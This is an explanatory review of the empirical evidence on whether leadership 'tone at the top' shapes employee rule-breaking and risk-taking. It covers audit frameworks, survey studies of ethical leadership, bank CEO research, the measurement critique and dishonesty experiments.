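# Does leadership tone change how people in organizations take risks and break rules? The empirical evidence

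## What leadership tone means and what would show that it matters

Leadership tone is the attitude toward rules, honesty and risk that leaders convey by what they say, do, reward and punish. Auditors and regulators usually call it "tone at the top" and treat it as a cause of employees' behavior. They expect employees to take the rules seriously when senior managers do, and misconduct to follow when managers overlook violations. Boards often blame tone after a corporate scandal. Researchers in accounting, psychology and management have tried to find out whether tone has this effect, but they disagree about how leaders affect employees and about what the data can prove.

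### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase owes much of its influence to the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting, a private American inquiry into why companies publish false accounts. James Treadway, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, led it from 1985 to 1987, and five accounting and finance associations paid for it. The Treadway Commission, as it is also known, called the tone that top management sets "the most important factor" in honest financial reporting (National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting, 1987).

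The Treadway Commission based its argument on a study of 119 fraud actions that the SEC brought between 1981 and 1986. Managers in those companies had repeatedly overridden the accounting controls. They could do so because such controls mostly govern routine transactions that junior employees process, and a senior manager can order an exception. The Commission concluded that an impressive rulebook would not prevent fraud under lax managers, and that a written code of conduct would work only if the top officers' attitude and behavior supported it.

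This is weak evidence that tone causes fraud. The 119 cases included no honest companies for comparison, and the Commission thought that the pressures and opportunities in these cases exist to some extent in every company. Its claim about tone was the judgment of experienced people, including a former chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, and nobody had measured an effect.

The sponsors continued as the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO) and built the judgment into a framework that companies could apply. COSO's *Internal Control* (1992) places tone in the "control environment", the foundation for everything else a company does to keep its operations and accounts in order. The chief executive sets the tone more than anyone else, and each manager below acts as a sort of chief executive for their own area. The 2013 revision named the board alongside senior management as the source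 of tone. The phrase is still in use. COSO issued twelve principles for boards in March 2026, and PwC, in *COSO's new board oversight principles*, lists the sixth as "Culture, conduct, and tone at the top".

*AS 2201*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, requires anyone auditing a company's internal control to evaluate the control environment, including the integrity and ethical values of top management. The PCAOB describes the control environment's effect on misstatements as important but indirect, and expects the auditor's evaluation to change how much testing they do elsewhere. Under another PCAOB standard, *AS 2110*, an auditor who finds a weakness in the control environment must also consider whether it points to a risk of fraud.

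The international auditing standard on fraud, IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It gives two reasons to examine managers' integrity. First, auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by employees, because managers can falsify records themselves or override controls that would stop anyone else. Second, employees "may be more likely to behave ethically" when management is committed to doing so. Only the second reason is a claim about influence, since the first would apply even if managers' behavior had no effect on employees.

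### What leaders say, do and reward

Leadership tone covers what leaders do, what they say and how the organization treats people who break its rules, and the three may not agree. COSO held that example is the most effective way to spread a message about ethics, that leaders must also put their standards into words, and that employees draw their own conclusions from how violators are treated. According to COSO, official policy states what management wants to happen, while culture determines which rules people obey, bend or ignore. The IAASB makes a similar distinction and warns auditors that managers who overlook petty theft or padded expenses may be just as lenient about larger frauds by key employees.

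Suppose the chief executive of a firm that sells farm machinery opens every sales meeting by saying that no order is worth a lie. She means it. Her own expense claims are exact, and she once turned down a large contract because the buyer wanted a bribe. One December, a regional manager books three January orders early to reach his annual target. She finds out, tells him privately not to do it again, lets him keep his bonus, and promotes him in the spring.

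Her tone seems strict in her speeches and expense claims, but promotion decisions suggest that reaching the target matters more than the date on the order. Averaging the three makes her look like a fairly ethical leader and obscures the promotion decisions, which the next regional manager with a shortfall will probably think about hardest.

If tone includes everything that leaders reward, the claim that tone matters is close to the claim that pay matters, which hardly anyone would deny. COSO listed unrealistic targets, pay that depends heavily on performance, and bonus plans with upper and lower cutoffs among the incentives to cheat. With a lower cutoff, a manager who falls just short gets nothing, so shifting one sale can be worth a great deal. Leaders usually approve those plans. The more interesting question is whether leaders' words, example and discipline change conduct while targets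 and pay stay the same.

### Kinds of conduct and kinds of measure

Risk behavior, meaning what people in an organization do that exposes it or others to harm, is just as broad. Researchers have mostly studied four kinds:

- Petty rule-breaking. Mayer, Kuenzi and colleagues (2009), in *How low does ethical leadership flow?*, asked how often people in a department did things like take property or come in late without permission, on a scale from "never" to "daily".
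- False reporting, from booking a sale early to inventing the customer.
- Tail risk at banks, the risk of rare, very large losses.
- Unsafe work, such as skipping a safety check to save time.

A finding about one of these may not hold for another. An employee who steals inventory harms the employer, but COSO noted that people who falsify accounts sometimes believe they are helping it. A leader who inspires great loyalty could therefore plausibly reduce theft and increase false reporting. Tail risk differs from both because a bank can take on a lot of it without breaking any rule, and the losses may not appear for years. When the Treadway Commission defined its subject, it distinguished false reporting from embezzlement, tax fraud and safety violations, but added that it believed the right tone should improve compliance with the law in general.

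The most common way to measure tone is to ask employees. Mayer and colleagues used the Ethical Leadership Scale, a ten-item questionnaire from 2005 on which employees rate their agreement with statements such as "Top management talks about the importance of ethics" on a five-point scale. These ratings measure what employees perceive, which matters because a leader's attitude is unlikely to influence people who do not perceive it. But many employees hardly know their top managers. Across 195 departments in 160 organizations, the department a person worked in accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in ratings of top management. Mayer and colleagues thought it fair to average coworkers' scores partly because they were similar, but people in different companies also gave similar scores.

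Other researchers look for evidence in executives' own behavior instead of asking employees. Some of it is public, such as how executives talk to analysts on earnings calls, which the IAASB suggests auditors might listen to. Some is private, such as having a criminal record or owning very expensive houses. Employees' moods can't distort this evidence, but employees may not know about the behavior. If chief executives with many speeding tickets also run companies with more misstated accounts, they may be reckless people who misstated the accounts themselves.

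The remaining option is to assign leaders or messages at random and compare what people do. A related method puts managers in hypothetical situations. In *What's wrong with the treadway commission report?*, Brief, Dukerich and colleagues gave executives and controllers (senior accountants) hypothetical reporting decisions to see whether personal values and codes of conduct affected fraud. Experiments give researchers control, but the conditions are less like those of an actual job, where a bonus may be at stake.

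### A strict manager and a clean branch

Take a bank branch with a strict manager and few violations. Did her strictness keep the violations down?

*On Making Causal Claims* (Antonakis, Bendahan and colleagues, 2010) sets three conditions for concluding that tone changes behavior: the cause must come before the effect, the two must reliably occur together, and nothing else may explain the link. The last is the hardest to meet. Ideally, researchers would compare the branch with itself, in the same year, under a lenient manager. Nobody can observe that, so they compare it with other branches, and the answer is reliable only to the extent that those branches are otherwise similar.

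Confounding means that a third factor affects both strictness and violations. For example, a branch may be in a prosperous town where staff reach their sales targets easily, so the manager can insist on the rules without missing those targets and the clerks have no reason to forge a signature. In a made-up case, strictness has no effect, each extra point of sales pressure adds two violations a year, and managers who are one point stricter work under half a point less pressure on average. Anyone who compares branches without accounting for sales pressure will find that each point of strictness goes with one fewer violation a year (2 × 0.5), and will wrongly attribute the whole difference to the managers' strictness. Adding more branches makes this wrong estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Adjusting for sales pressure helps, but only if researchers think to measure it.

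Reverse causation is the possibility that a clean record led to the strictness. A manager whose staff give no trouble can be strict about small things, while one with an unruly team may have given up. The bias can also run the other way. A manager who tightens the rules after a string of violations will look strict and have a bad record, so strictness may seem harmful even if it helps.

Selection could also explain why the strict manager's branch is more careful. Head office may have sent her to a branch that was already careful. Clerks also sort themselves. Mayer and colleagues cite a theory that people join and stay in groups that suit them and leave those that don't. If the careless clerks quit and go to work for the bank across the street, the manager has improved her branch without changing how any clerk behaves. Her bank's board should be pleased, but a regulator responsible for both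 banks has gained nothing, because the careless clerks still work at one of them.

Same-source bias can arise when the same clerks rate both a manager's ethics and her branch's violations. Clerks who like her will tend to rate both more favorably than clerks who resent her, so the two ratings will correlate even if her strictness makes no difference. Antonakis and colleagues point out that if she picks the clerks who rate her, she will probably pick ones who like her. Mayer and colleagues also asked supervisors to rate rule-breaking in their departments, which helps somewhat, though supervisors have their own reasons to report a well-behaved department. Official records don't depend on the clerks' opinions of the manager, but a strict manager may log more violations because she looks harder.

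Most clerks never meet the chief executive, so any influence from the top probably passes through people in between. The trickle-down model describes this process, called mediation, in which the chief executive affects the branch manager, who affects the clerks. Mediation is hard to establish because, even if the bank chose its chief executive at random, the branch managers who followed the new example would not be a random group. They might be the ones with easy targets. Antonakis and colleagues warn that the widely used statistical test for mediation does not account for this and gives biased estimates.

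Random assignment is the best remedy for many of these problems. If the bank drew lots to decide which branches got strict managers, strict and lenient managers would get about equal shares of prosperous towns and careful clerks, and head office's preferences and the branch's past record would not affect who went where. Clerks could still quit afterward, and the researcher would still need a measure of violations that did not come from the people rating the manager.

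Leadership researchers had mostly not dealt with these problems by 2010. Antonakis and colleagues reviewed 110 leadership articles published in leading journals over the previous decade and found that they left between 66 and 90 percent of the relevant threats to a causal claim unaddressed. An estimate with these flaws can be too large, too small or of the wrong sign, so the review does not show that the true effects are zero.

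### The three views

Many scholars of ethical leadership hold that people learn what is acceptable by watching those above them and seeing who gets rewarded and who gets punished. On this view, honest and consistent leaders have less misconduct below them, whether they influence employees directly or through supervisors.

Critics reply that employees' ratings of their leaders cannot show that leaders affect misconduct. Leaders may well matter, but confounding, selection or simply liking the leader could also produce a correlation between these ratings and how much misconduct employees report. Only random assignment, or a real-world event that comes close to it, can separate these explanations.

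Others think that supervisors, targets and pay determine how employees behave. Employees deal with their supervisor every day, and the supervisor interprets the policy and hands out praise and penalties. If people's pay or jobs depend on a target that nobody can reach honestly, some of them will cheat, whatever the chief executive says about integrity.

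## The case that leaders set the conduct of employees

The belief that leaders shape conduct draws on the psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory. Bandura held that by watching what others do and what happens to them, people can learn almost anything they can learn from their own experience. *Ethical leadership* (Brown, Treviño and Harrison, 2005) applied this theory to the workplace, arguing that employees look to leaders in particular because leaders have status and control other people's pay and careers.

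Brown and colleagues define ethical leaders as people who behave in ways that followers consider appropriate, for example by being honest and fair, and who promote such behavior. These leaders talk with followers about it, reward it, discipline people who break the rules, and weigh the ethics of their own decisions. Brown and colleagues deliberately left "appropriate" vague because some cultures accept employees who criticize their company in public and others do not.

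Brown and colleagues think employees may miss a leader's honest example unless the leader draws attention to it, because they hear so much about sales and profits. Employees also learn from what happens to their colleagues. The chief executive of the farm-machinery firm reprimanded her regional manager privately but promoted him publicly, so the other managers saw only the promotion.

Mayer and colleagues add another explanation, social exchange. Employees who feel that a leader treats them fairly want to give something back, for instance by not dragging out work to get overtime. Employees who feel mistreated may want revenge, but retaliating against the boss could get them fired, so they harm the company instead. Kindness from a supervisor who never mentions the rules or visibly disciplines anyone should still keep theft low if gratitude matters more than social learning, but should do much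 less to reduce theft if social learning matters more. Mayer and colleagues did not measure whether employees had imitated anyone or felt indebted, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

### Ten statements about the boss

Brown and colleagues built and tested the Ethical Leadership Scale in seven studies. They wrote 48 statements about leaders, tried them on 154 MBA students and eventually cut them to ten. Employees rate how far they agree that their supervisor, for example, "disciplines employees who violate ethical standards", "can be trusted" or "listens to what employees have to say". In surveys of 127 and 184 employees at an American financial services firm, people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so it made sense to combine the ratings into a single score.

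In the fourth study, 20 academics and doctoral students judged how well each statement fit the definition. They thought all ten fit, but the three statements about trust, listening and having employees' interests at heart described an ordinary considerate boss about as well or better. In the next two studies, 87 MBA students and 123 undergraduates rated a recent supervisor. Scores did not depend on the rater's age, sex or tendency to give socially desirable answers. But they correlated at .76, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one, with how much the rater trusted the supervisor to care about them. A high score may therefore partly mean that employees like their supervisor.

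The seventh study is the most convincing because different people rated the supervisor and the outcomes. Brown and colleagues drew separate random samples of employees from each work group at the financial firm. One sample rated the supervisor's ethics, and the other described how the group worked. Across 183 groups, those whose supervisors were rated more ethical had members who were more satisfied with the supervisor (a correlation of .22), put in more extra effort (.21) and felt more comfortable bringing the supervisor bad news (.17). Individual raters' likes and dislikes cannot explain these correlations, although a good year for the whole group might. The correlations are also small. At .17, two measures share only about 3 percent of their variation.

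None of the seven studies measured misconduct. The closest outcome they measured was willingness to report problems, which can reduce misconduct because a supervisor who hears about one forged signature can prevent the next. But people can feel free to speak up and still pad their expenses. The employees also rated only their direct supervisors, so these results are not direct evidence about tone at the top.

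### From top managers to the department

Mayer and colleagues used the scale to study both misconduct and top managers. The 195 departments they surveyed belonged to insurers, retailers, manufacturers and other organizations in the southeastern United States. In each department a contact person handed questionnaires to five employees and their supervisor. Employees rated the ethics of top management and of the supervisor. Employees and supervisors each reported group deviance, meaning rule-breaking by members of the department. Departments with better-rated leaders had less of it:

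| Whose ethics employees rated | Correlation with deviance reported by supervisors | Correlation with deviance reported by employees |
|---|---|---|
| Top managers | −.18 | −.32 |
| Supervisors | −.35 | −.43 |

The supervisors' reports of deviance are the better test, because they did not come from the employees who rated the leaders. Employees' ratings of top managers shared about 3 percent of their variation with these reports (.18 squared), and their ratings of supervisors shared about 12 percent (.35 squared). Both correlations were larger when employees rated both the leaders and the deviance, as one would expect from same-source bias.

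The true relationships could also be stronger than these figures. Departments differed so little in their ratings of top managers that an average of four or five ratings did not reliably show which departments had more ethical leaders. The reliability of those averages was .23, and researchers usually want at least .70. Random noise weakens a correlation, and the standard correction for it would turn −.18 into about −.38 (−.18 divided by the square root of .23). That correction assumes that errors in the ratings are unrelated to deviance, which may not be true.

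Mayer and colleagues then tested the trickle-down model. They expected supervisors to copy top managers partly because top managers decide who gets promoted. Before they included the ratings of supervisors in the calculation, where top management was rated one standard deviation higher, supervisors reported .18 standard deviations less deviance. After they included those ratings, the coefficient was −.43 for supervisors and +.12 for top managers, and the coefficient for top managers was too small to distinguish from zero.

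The original relationship can be split into a part that runs through supervisors and a part that doesn't. A top-management rating one standard deviation higher went with a supervisor rating .72 standard deviations higher, so the part through supervisors is .72 × −.43, or −.31. Adding the remaining .12 gives −.19, which matches the original −.18 apart from rounding. Mayer and colleagues concluded that top managers affect employees through supervisors.

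But the same numbers would appear if employees who rarely see top managers guessed at those managers' ethics from their own supervisor's behavior. The supervisor would then affect both deviance and employees' opinion of top management, and top managers might have no influence. Mayer and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, which they acknowledge makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about cause. Their mediation test also cannot rule out a hidden factor that affects both supervisors and deviance, the problem that Antonakis and colleagues described.

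The .72 is probably too high, because the same employees rated both levels of management. To check, Mayer and colleagues randomly split each of the 172 departments that had at least four employees into two halves. When they used one half's ratings of top managers and the other half's ratings of supervisors, .72 fell to .36. Some of the drop must be same-source bias, and some is probably noise, since each average now came from only two or three people. But a link remained, and the mediation pattern also appeared in the split samples.

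The misconduct in this study was mild, and the average answer was between "once" and "a few times" in the past year. Safety research offers some support for extending the model to more serious matters. Mayer and colleagues cite Zohar and Luria (2005), who found that top managers' leadership on safety was linked to employees' safety through the supervisors between them.

Using accounting figures, Detert and colleagues (2007) found no significant relationship between ethical leadership in restaurants and food loss, the gap between what a restaurant's food cost and what it should have cost. They suggested that this might be because the jobs are low-paid and low-skilled, or because restaurant work raises few ethical questions with unclear answers. Food loss is also a rough measure of misconduct, since it presumably includes honest waste. Still, the result is awkward for the view that leaders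 set employees' conduct, because the relationship disappeared when the evidence came from accounting figures.

### Cheating for the company

Some employees break rules to help their employer, for example by misleading a customer to save a sale. Researchers call this unethical pro-organizational behavior. Social exchange could encourage it, because a grateful employee might return a leader's kindness by hiding poor quarterly results.

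Harun and Mohd Taib, in *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees' Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour*, studied the opposite sort of leader, one who is abusive, exploitative or authoritarian. They found 129 studies from 2014 to 2024 and pooled the results of 12, which had 6,892 participants in China, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, Iran and the United States. Employees with such leaders cheated more on the organization's behalf, and the relationship was moderate in size. Gratitude is evidently not the only reason employees cheat for a company, and fear of the boss may be another.

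Results varied between studies by more than chance would explain, so the average may be a poor guide to any one workplace. Harun and Mohd Taib also saw signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, but a check that estimates how many studies are missing gave them no reason to adjust the result. The finding concerns bad leaders, and a bully may drive people to cheat even if an exceptionally upright leader gets no better conduct than an ordinary one.

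There is much more research on ethical leaders. Peng and Kim pooled 301 samples, about three times as many as Ng and Feldman had in 2015. They found that ethical leadership was linked to counterproductive behavior (conduct that harms the organization or its members) most strongly through ethical culture. That fits social learning theory fairly well, since a culture includes a shared sense of what people can get away with.

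### Cars, boats and risk controls

Researchers can use company records instead of employees' opinions of their leaders. In *Bank CEO materialism*, Bushman, Davidson and colleagues (2018) studied whether banks behave differently under chief executives with expensive tastes. Psychologists have found that materialistic people are more willing to bend ethical rules to get what they want and less concerned about harm to others. A chief executive's taste for luxury might therefore reflect an attitude that also affects how they run the bank.

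The details are in the 2017 working paper. Licensed private investigators and public property records supplied information on what 445 chief executives of 284 financial firms owned. Bushman and colleagues classed a chief executive as materialistic for owning any one of these:

- a car that cost more than $75,000
- a boat longer than 25 feet
- a home worth more than twice the typical price around the firm's headquarters, or a second home that was similarly expensive for its area.

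About 60 percent of the chief executives qualified as materialistic, so the label was not limited to an extravagant few. The materialistic chief executives were less wealthy on average than the others, with a net worth of about $74 million compared with about $164 million.

To measure risk controls, Bushman and colleagues used an index that other researchers had built from banks' public filings. A bank scores higher if, for example, it has a senior and well-paid chief risk officer and a board risk committee that meets often. Banks with materialistic chief executives averaged .58 and the others .72, a gap of a little under half the index's standard deviation of .33. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between banks, and it shrank to between .04 and .06 when the researchers controlled for them.

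Bushman and colleagues also examined changes of chief executive. When a materialistic chief executive replaced one who was not, the index fell by about .09, which was only just statistically significant by a lenient test. When the reverse happened, it rose by about .22, or two-thirds of a standard deviation, and the statistical evidence was much stronger. The index did not change significantly when the new chief executive was of the same type as the old one. Bushman and colleagues suggest that strong controls are harder to dismantle than weak ones are to improve.

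Bushman and colleagues also examined share trades by senior executives other than the chief executive during the government bailout of October 2008 to June 2009, when advance knowledge of the government's plans was valuable. At banks with materialistic chief executives, these trades predicted the bank's later returns. At the other banks, the relationship was less than half as strong and could have been due to chance. This suggests that executives under materialistic leaders traded more on inside information, though it does not prove that any particular executive did so.

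Three of the same researchers had earlier found a similar pattern outside finance. Bushman and colleagues report that materialistic chief executives were no more likely than others to commit fraud themselves, but other insiders at their companies were more likely to. This is some of the best evidence for the first view because it concerns serious misconduct by people other than the leader.

Banks with materialistic chief executives also had higher tail risk. On their worst 5 percent of trading days, about 13 days a year, their shares fell by an average of 5.1 percent, compared with 4.7 percent at other banks. After adjustment for other differences, the gap was about 0.2 percentage points a day in normal years and 0.8 in 2007 and 2008. The banks with materialistic chief executives also did better on their best days, so their shareholders may have been content with the risk.

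In similar research described by Tilburg University, banks with narcissistic chief executives put more money into high-risk derivatives before the financial crisis. The effect was stronger where stock options encouraged risk-taking and weaker where the board had experienced, independent directors.

It is less clear how much of this is leadership tone, since most employees will never see the chief executive's boat. A chief executive can also weaken controls without setting any example, by giving the chief risk officer a junior post and a small budget, and people below may then take more risk because nobody stops them. Bushman and colleagues found that materialism still predicted tail risk after they accounted for the risk-control index, so weak controls are probably not the whole explanation. The rest could come from culture or from the chief executive's own decisions about what the bank buys.

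### Boards choose their leaders

A board that wants to take more risk may hire a chief executive who will do so. Controls would then weaken after the new leader arrived, even if the board would have weakened them under any chief executive. Bushman and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Banks switched between materialistic and non-materialistic chief executives after 53 percent of forced departures but only 33 percent of routine ones, which suggests that some boards wanted a different sort of leader. The share of banks with materialistic chief executives also rose from 47 percent in 1994 to 67 percent in 2004, as deregulation gave banks more room to grow and take risks.

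Controls had not been moving in either direction before the chief executive changed, which makes it less likely that the new one merely inherited a gradual change. The board could still have chosen a new strategy and a new chief executive at the same time. Deaths in office would be the best test, since the board does not choose when they happen, but there were too few of them.

Hagendorff, Saunders and colleagues (2017), in *The Wolves of Wall Street*, give another reason for caution about traits that outsiders can observe. They tried to explain differences in eight business policies at American banks, such as how much a bank lends and how far it relies on deposits. Detailed information about executives' pay added less than 1 percent to the variation explained by the banks' own characteristics, and age, education, career history and other biographical details added about 3 percent. They did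 not test luxury possessions, which may reveal more than education or age, but their results make it a little surprising that a car or a boat predicts so much.

Yet Hagendorff and colleagues also found that individual managers mattered a good deal. They followed executives who moved between banks, such as Jamie Dimon, who went from Bank One to JPMorgan. These moves linked 74 banks and let the researchers separate policies associated with a manager from those associated with a bank. Managers' "styles" accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in policy, and pay and biography explained only about 5 percent of the differences in style. Leaders may therefore matter in ways that a regulator cannot easily identify from a résumé. But the study examined what banks buy and how they fund it, so it does not show that a manager's style changes how honestly employees behave.

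Selection is a problem here too. Hagendorff and colleagues found that boards more closely aligned with shareholders were more likely to appoint managers who favored taking risks. They also discuss Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), who found no significant shift in investment or financing after changes of chief executive that were unrelated to a company's strategy. Dittmar and Duchin later found that policy did not change on average but did vary with the new chief executive's professional experience.

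## Whether the link is causal: the dispute over ratings and the experiments

Most of the evidence that leaders influence ordinary employees comes from questionnaires, and critics doubt that these measure leaders' behavior. In *A fatal flaw*, Fischer, Dietz and Antonakis (2023) object to the wording of the statements. The Ethical Leadership Scale combines descriptions of what a leader does, such as asking "what is the right thing to do?" before a decision, with employees' judgments of the leader, such as "can be trusted." Two employees who have watched the same supervisor can disagree about whether he or she can be trusted, so a high score may reflect the leader's conduct or the employee's opinion.

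Other scales have the same problem. Banks, Fischer and colleagues (2021) examined seven common definitions of ethical leadership and found that none referred only to what leaders do. Some mixed behavior with a judgment of whether it was appropriate or helpful, and the rest with a judgment of the leader's virtues or intentions.

This matters because employees' opinions may correlate with their behavior. A clerk who thinks well of people in general may trust her manager and also be unlikely to forge a signature. If enough clerks are like her, ratings of managers will predict forgery even if every manager behaves the same way.

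### One speech, two presidents

Fischer and colleagues tested this by holding the leader's behavior constant. In one experiment, 689 Americans read an excerpt from a president's inaugural address. Some believed that George W. Bush had given it, some that Bill Clinton had, and some knew only that the speaker was a former president. In each group, about half read Bush's words and half read Clinton's, and only 73 people identified the actual speaker. Participants rated the speaker on the Ethical Leadership Scale, then chose whether to keep 50 pence or give it to that president's charity.

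The ratings depended on the reader's politics. On a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, each step toward conservative raised the rating by .18 points more for "Bush" than for "Clinton". The estimates imply that the most liberal readers rated the speaker about half a point lower if they thought he was Bush rather than Clinton, and the most conservative readers rated him about half a point higher.

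The ratings also predicted donations. Among people who had the same speaker in mind, each extra point on the scale was associated with about an 11-percentage-point higher chance of donating, after adjusting for which excerpt they read. The relationship was just as strong for the unnamed president, which suggests that it wasn't due to readers' knowledge of Bush's real conduct.

Another experiment raises a more serious problem for workplace surveys. Fischer and colleagues showed 408 people a video of a manager urging workers to prepare letters for a charity appeal, then told some that his team had averaged 300 letters and others that it had averaged 100. The higher figure raised ratings of his ethics by almost half a standard deviation, although it concerned only output. Brown and colleagues had different employees rate the leader and the outcomes, but that does not remove the bias when everyone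 in the branch knows it had a good year. They may all then think better of the manager, and few will have needed to cheat to reach their targets.

The results were weaker among 367 people from a Swiss university's volunteer pool, who all watched the same video. Those told that the manager was very good at making workers feel respected rated his ethics .54 points higher than the others did, but the ratings did not predict donations overall. Higher ratings went with slightly more donations among people who had heard the more flattering account and slightly fewer among the others, though neither pattern was statistically significant at the usual level. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the information strongly affected donations, leaving less for the ratings to explain. But the correlation between the information and donations was only −.08, which could easily be due to chance.

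All three experiments support the claim that things other than a leader's behavior affect ratings, and two clearly support the claim that ratings can predict what people do when the leader's behavior is held constant. None of them can show how much of a rating in a real workplace is opinion, because participants saw or read about a leader for only a few minutes, whereas employees may have years of behavior to go on. Fischer and colleagues accept that their experiments do not settle whether behavior or opinion predicts conduct better.

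### The defense of ratings

*The evolution of leadership* (Liden, Wang and Wang, 2025), a review of a century of leadership research, discusses the criticism of survey measures. Liden helped develop one of the questionnaires that Fischer and colleagues tested. Part of the review suggests a defense of ratings: followers compare a leader with their own idea of what a leader should be, and the traits they perceive may matter more than the leader's actual traits. If so, a rating that includes the employee's opinion captures what influences the employee.

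Fischer and colleagues had anticipated this argument. They agree that followers' opinions matter, but point out that these opinions have their own causes, such as the leader's past success or shared politics. Researchers who treat an opinion as the cause of good conduct have to rule out that one of those causes produced both the opinion and the conduct.

In a commentary on the review, Fischer and coauthors argue that Liden and colleagues did not fully address three problems: the mixing of behavior with opinion, hidden factors that distort the estimates, and the habit of describing correlations as effects. They think better statistics cannot fix the first problem, because the concept itself is unclear. The two sides partly agree on what to study next. Liden and colleagues want more research on combinations of leadership behaviors and on how leaders use authority, and Fischer and coauthors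 propose studying behavior, opinion and context separately.

The critics have the stronger case on whether ratings show that leaders reduce misconduct. Even if clerks behave honestly because they trust their manager, a bank that wants more honest clerks needs to know what the manager did to earn that trust, and the rating doesn't record that. Leaders' behavior may still have an effect, but to find out, researchers have to change how leaders behave and measure how followers respond.

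### A request not to cheat

Fischer and colleagues did this in their last experiment. They paid 543 people to search each of 20 grids of numbers for a pair that added up to exactly 10, with a bonus of 10 pence for each grid a participant claimed to have solved. Only five grids had a solution, so each participant could make up to 15 false claims. Some of these may have been honest mistakes, but those should be equally common in both groups.

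Before the task, everyone watched a video of a leader who asked them not to cheat. About half were randomly assigned a version with more signals of ethical leadership. In the model that included scores on the Ethical Leadership Scale, the coefficient for the extra signals was −0.25. The model predicts the logarithm of the number of false claims, so this coefficient means a fall of about 22 percent in the expected number (e<sup>−0.25</sup> ≈ 0.78). The average participant made 2.8 false claims, so the extra signals prevented roughly 0.6 of a claim per person, worth 6 pence.

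The estimate falls just short of statistical significance, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 40 percent fewer false claims to 1 percent more. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a leader's words reduce cheating.

Scores on the Ethical Leadership Scale were only .10 points higher after the video with more ethical signals, a difference that could be chance. Someone relying on the scale would have concluded that the two leaders were about equally ethical, even though one of them may have prevented a fifth of the cheating.

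Fischer and colleagues emphasize a different result, which they consider clearer than the evidence for the signals. After accounting for differences between the videos, people who rated the leader one point higher made about 14 percent fewer false claims. But the evidence for the two results is similarly strong. Both estimates were about two standard errors from zero, and the one for ratings fell to 1.79 standard errors under an alternative method of calculating the error.

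The videos came from Banks and colleagues (2022), whose result Fischer and colleagues say they did not replicate. Fischer and colleagues had cut a passage in which the more ethical leader told participants they could change their answers, because it might have affected cheating by itself. The cut may explain the weaker result. The second experiment may also have been too small to establish a real effect, and a 22 percent reduction would be well worth having if it is real.

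### Leaders who choose their own words

A scripted video shows what a leader's words can do, but real leaders decide for themselves whether to encourage honesty. d'Adda, Darai and Weber (2014), in *Do Leaders Affect Ethical Conduct?*, let them decide. They ran the experiment with 320 people at the University of Birmingham, in sessions of 20:

1. Each person rolled a die in private and reported a number. A higher number earned a bigger share of a common prize, and nobody could check it. Once the average report rose above 3.5, the average for a fair die, the prize shrank. Lying therefore paid the liar and cost everyone else.
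2. The researchers divided each session at random into five "firms" of four people, and chose one person in each firm at random as its leader.
3. For ten rounds, the three workers in each firm rolled and reported, and the firms competed for the prize. Leaders received a quarter of their firm's profit, so they gained when their workers lied.
4. Leaders had different powers in different sessions. Some could send their workers a written message before each round. Some could divide 45 percent of the firm's profit among the workers after seeing what each had reported. Some could do both and some could do neither.

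The power to send messages raised workers' reports by 0.75 points, in a model that accounts for the maximum report of six. The power to pay bonuses made no significant difference (−0.10). Workers whose leaders could only send messages were paid under the same rules as workers whose leaders were powerless, so words changed conduct while the pay rules stayed the same. This is very hard to show with surveys of real workplaces.

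To see whether the leader's own honesty mattered, d'Adda and colleagues classed leaders as dishonest if they had reported a six in the first step. This is a crude test. About 38 percent of people reported a six, when about 17 percent should have rolled one, so perhaps four in ten of the "dishonest" group had simply been lucky. The label still predicted what workers did, but only if the leader had some power:

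| Leader's power | Average report under "dishonest" leaders | Average report under other leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Could send messages, pay bonuses or both | 4.82 | 4.54 |
| Could do neither | 4.25 | 4.29 |

Workers never learned what their leader had reported in the first step, so they could not have copied it. The leaders must have influenced them through messages or bonuses. Workers were randomly assigned to leaders, so selection does not explain the gap either. The leaders' dishonesty may not be the only cause, since men, younger people and economics students reported higher numbers in the first step, and they may also lead differently in other ways.

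Most leaders encouraged lying. In 71 percent of cases they sent at least one message in favor of high numbers, while in only 31 percent they sent one in favor of honesty or low numbers. Reports were about 0.7 points lower when leaders appealed to honesty and about 1.3 points lower when they asked directly for low numbers. These figures are less reliable than the 0.75, because leaders chose what to write and may have appealed to honesty when their workers were already inclined to it. They still suggest that leaders' messages can discourage lying as well as encourage it.

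The result for bonuses does not show that pay is unimportant, because most leaders hardly used bonuses to reward lying. The correlation between a worker's report and bonus averaged only about .10. Where leaders did pay more for higher numbers, misreporting rose. Reports were an estimated 1.0 to 1.3 points higher when bonuses followed them perfectly than when bonuses ignored them, depending on what else the model included. The experiment measured the effect of giving leaders the power to pay bonuses. A company that ties bonuses to sales has already decided how to use that power, so the result may not apply there.

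The version that d'Adda, Darai and colleagues (2017) published under the same title adds a second experiment, in which firms did not compete directly. The same relationships appeared but were weaker. Leaders may therefore have less influence over cheating when there is less to gain from it.

Followers can also influence their leaders. In a follow-up to a recent team experiment, Grosch, Mueller, Rau and colleagues (2025) found that women leaders acted dishonestly when they expected most of their team to do so. A survey of such teams would show dishonest leaders with dishonest followers, and researchers could easily conclude that the leaders had caused the dishonesty when they had only matched what they expected from their teams.

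### The kind finance chief

A leader can treat staff well without being strict about rules. *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2020) tested how financial executives respond to a chief financial officer's (CFO's) tone. The executives were willing to misreport earnings when the CFO was kind to employees and not aggressive about earnings, whether or not smaller indiscretions had come first. A harsh, aggressive CFO did not make them more likely to move from minor indiscretions to misreporting.

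Auditors who evaluated executives' decisions under the same conditions assumed the opposite and judged the risk of fraud to be higher under the negative tone. If the executives' behavior is typical, auditors could be looking for fraud in the wrong companies.

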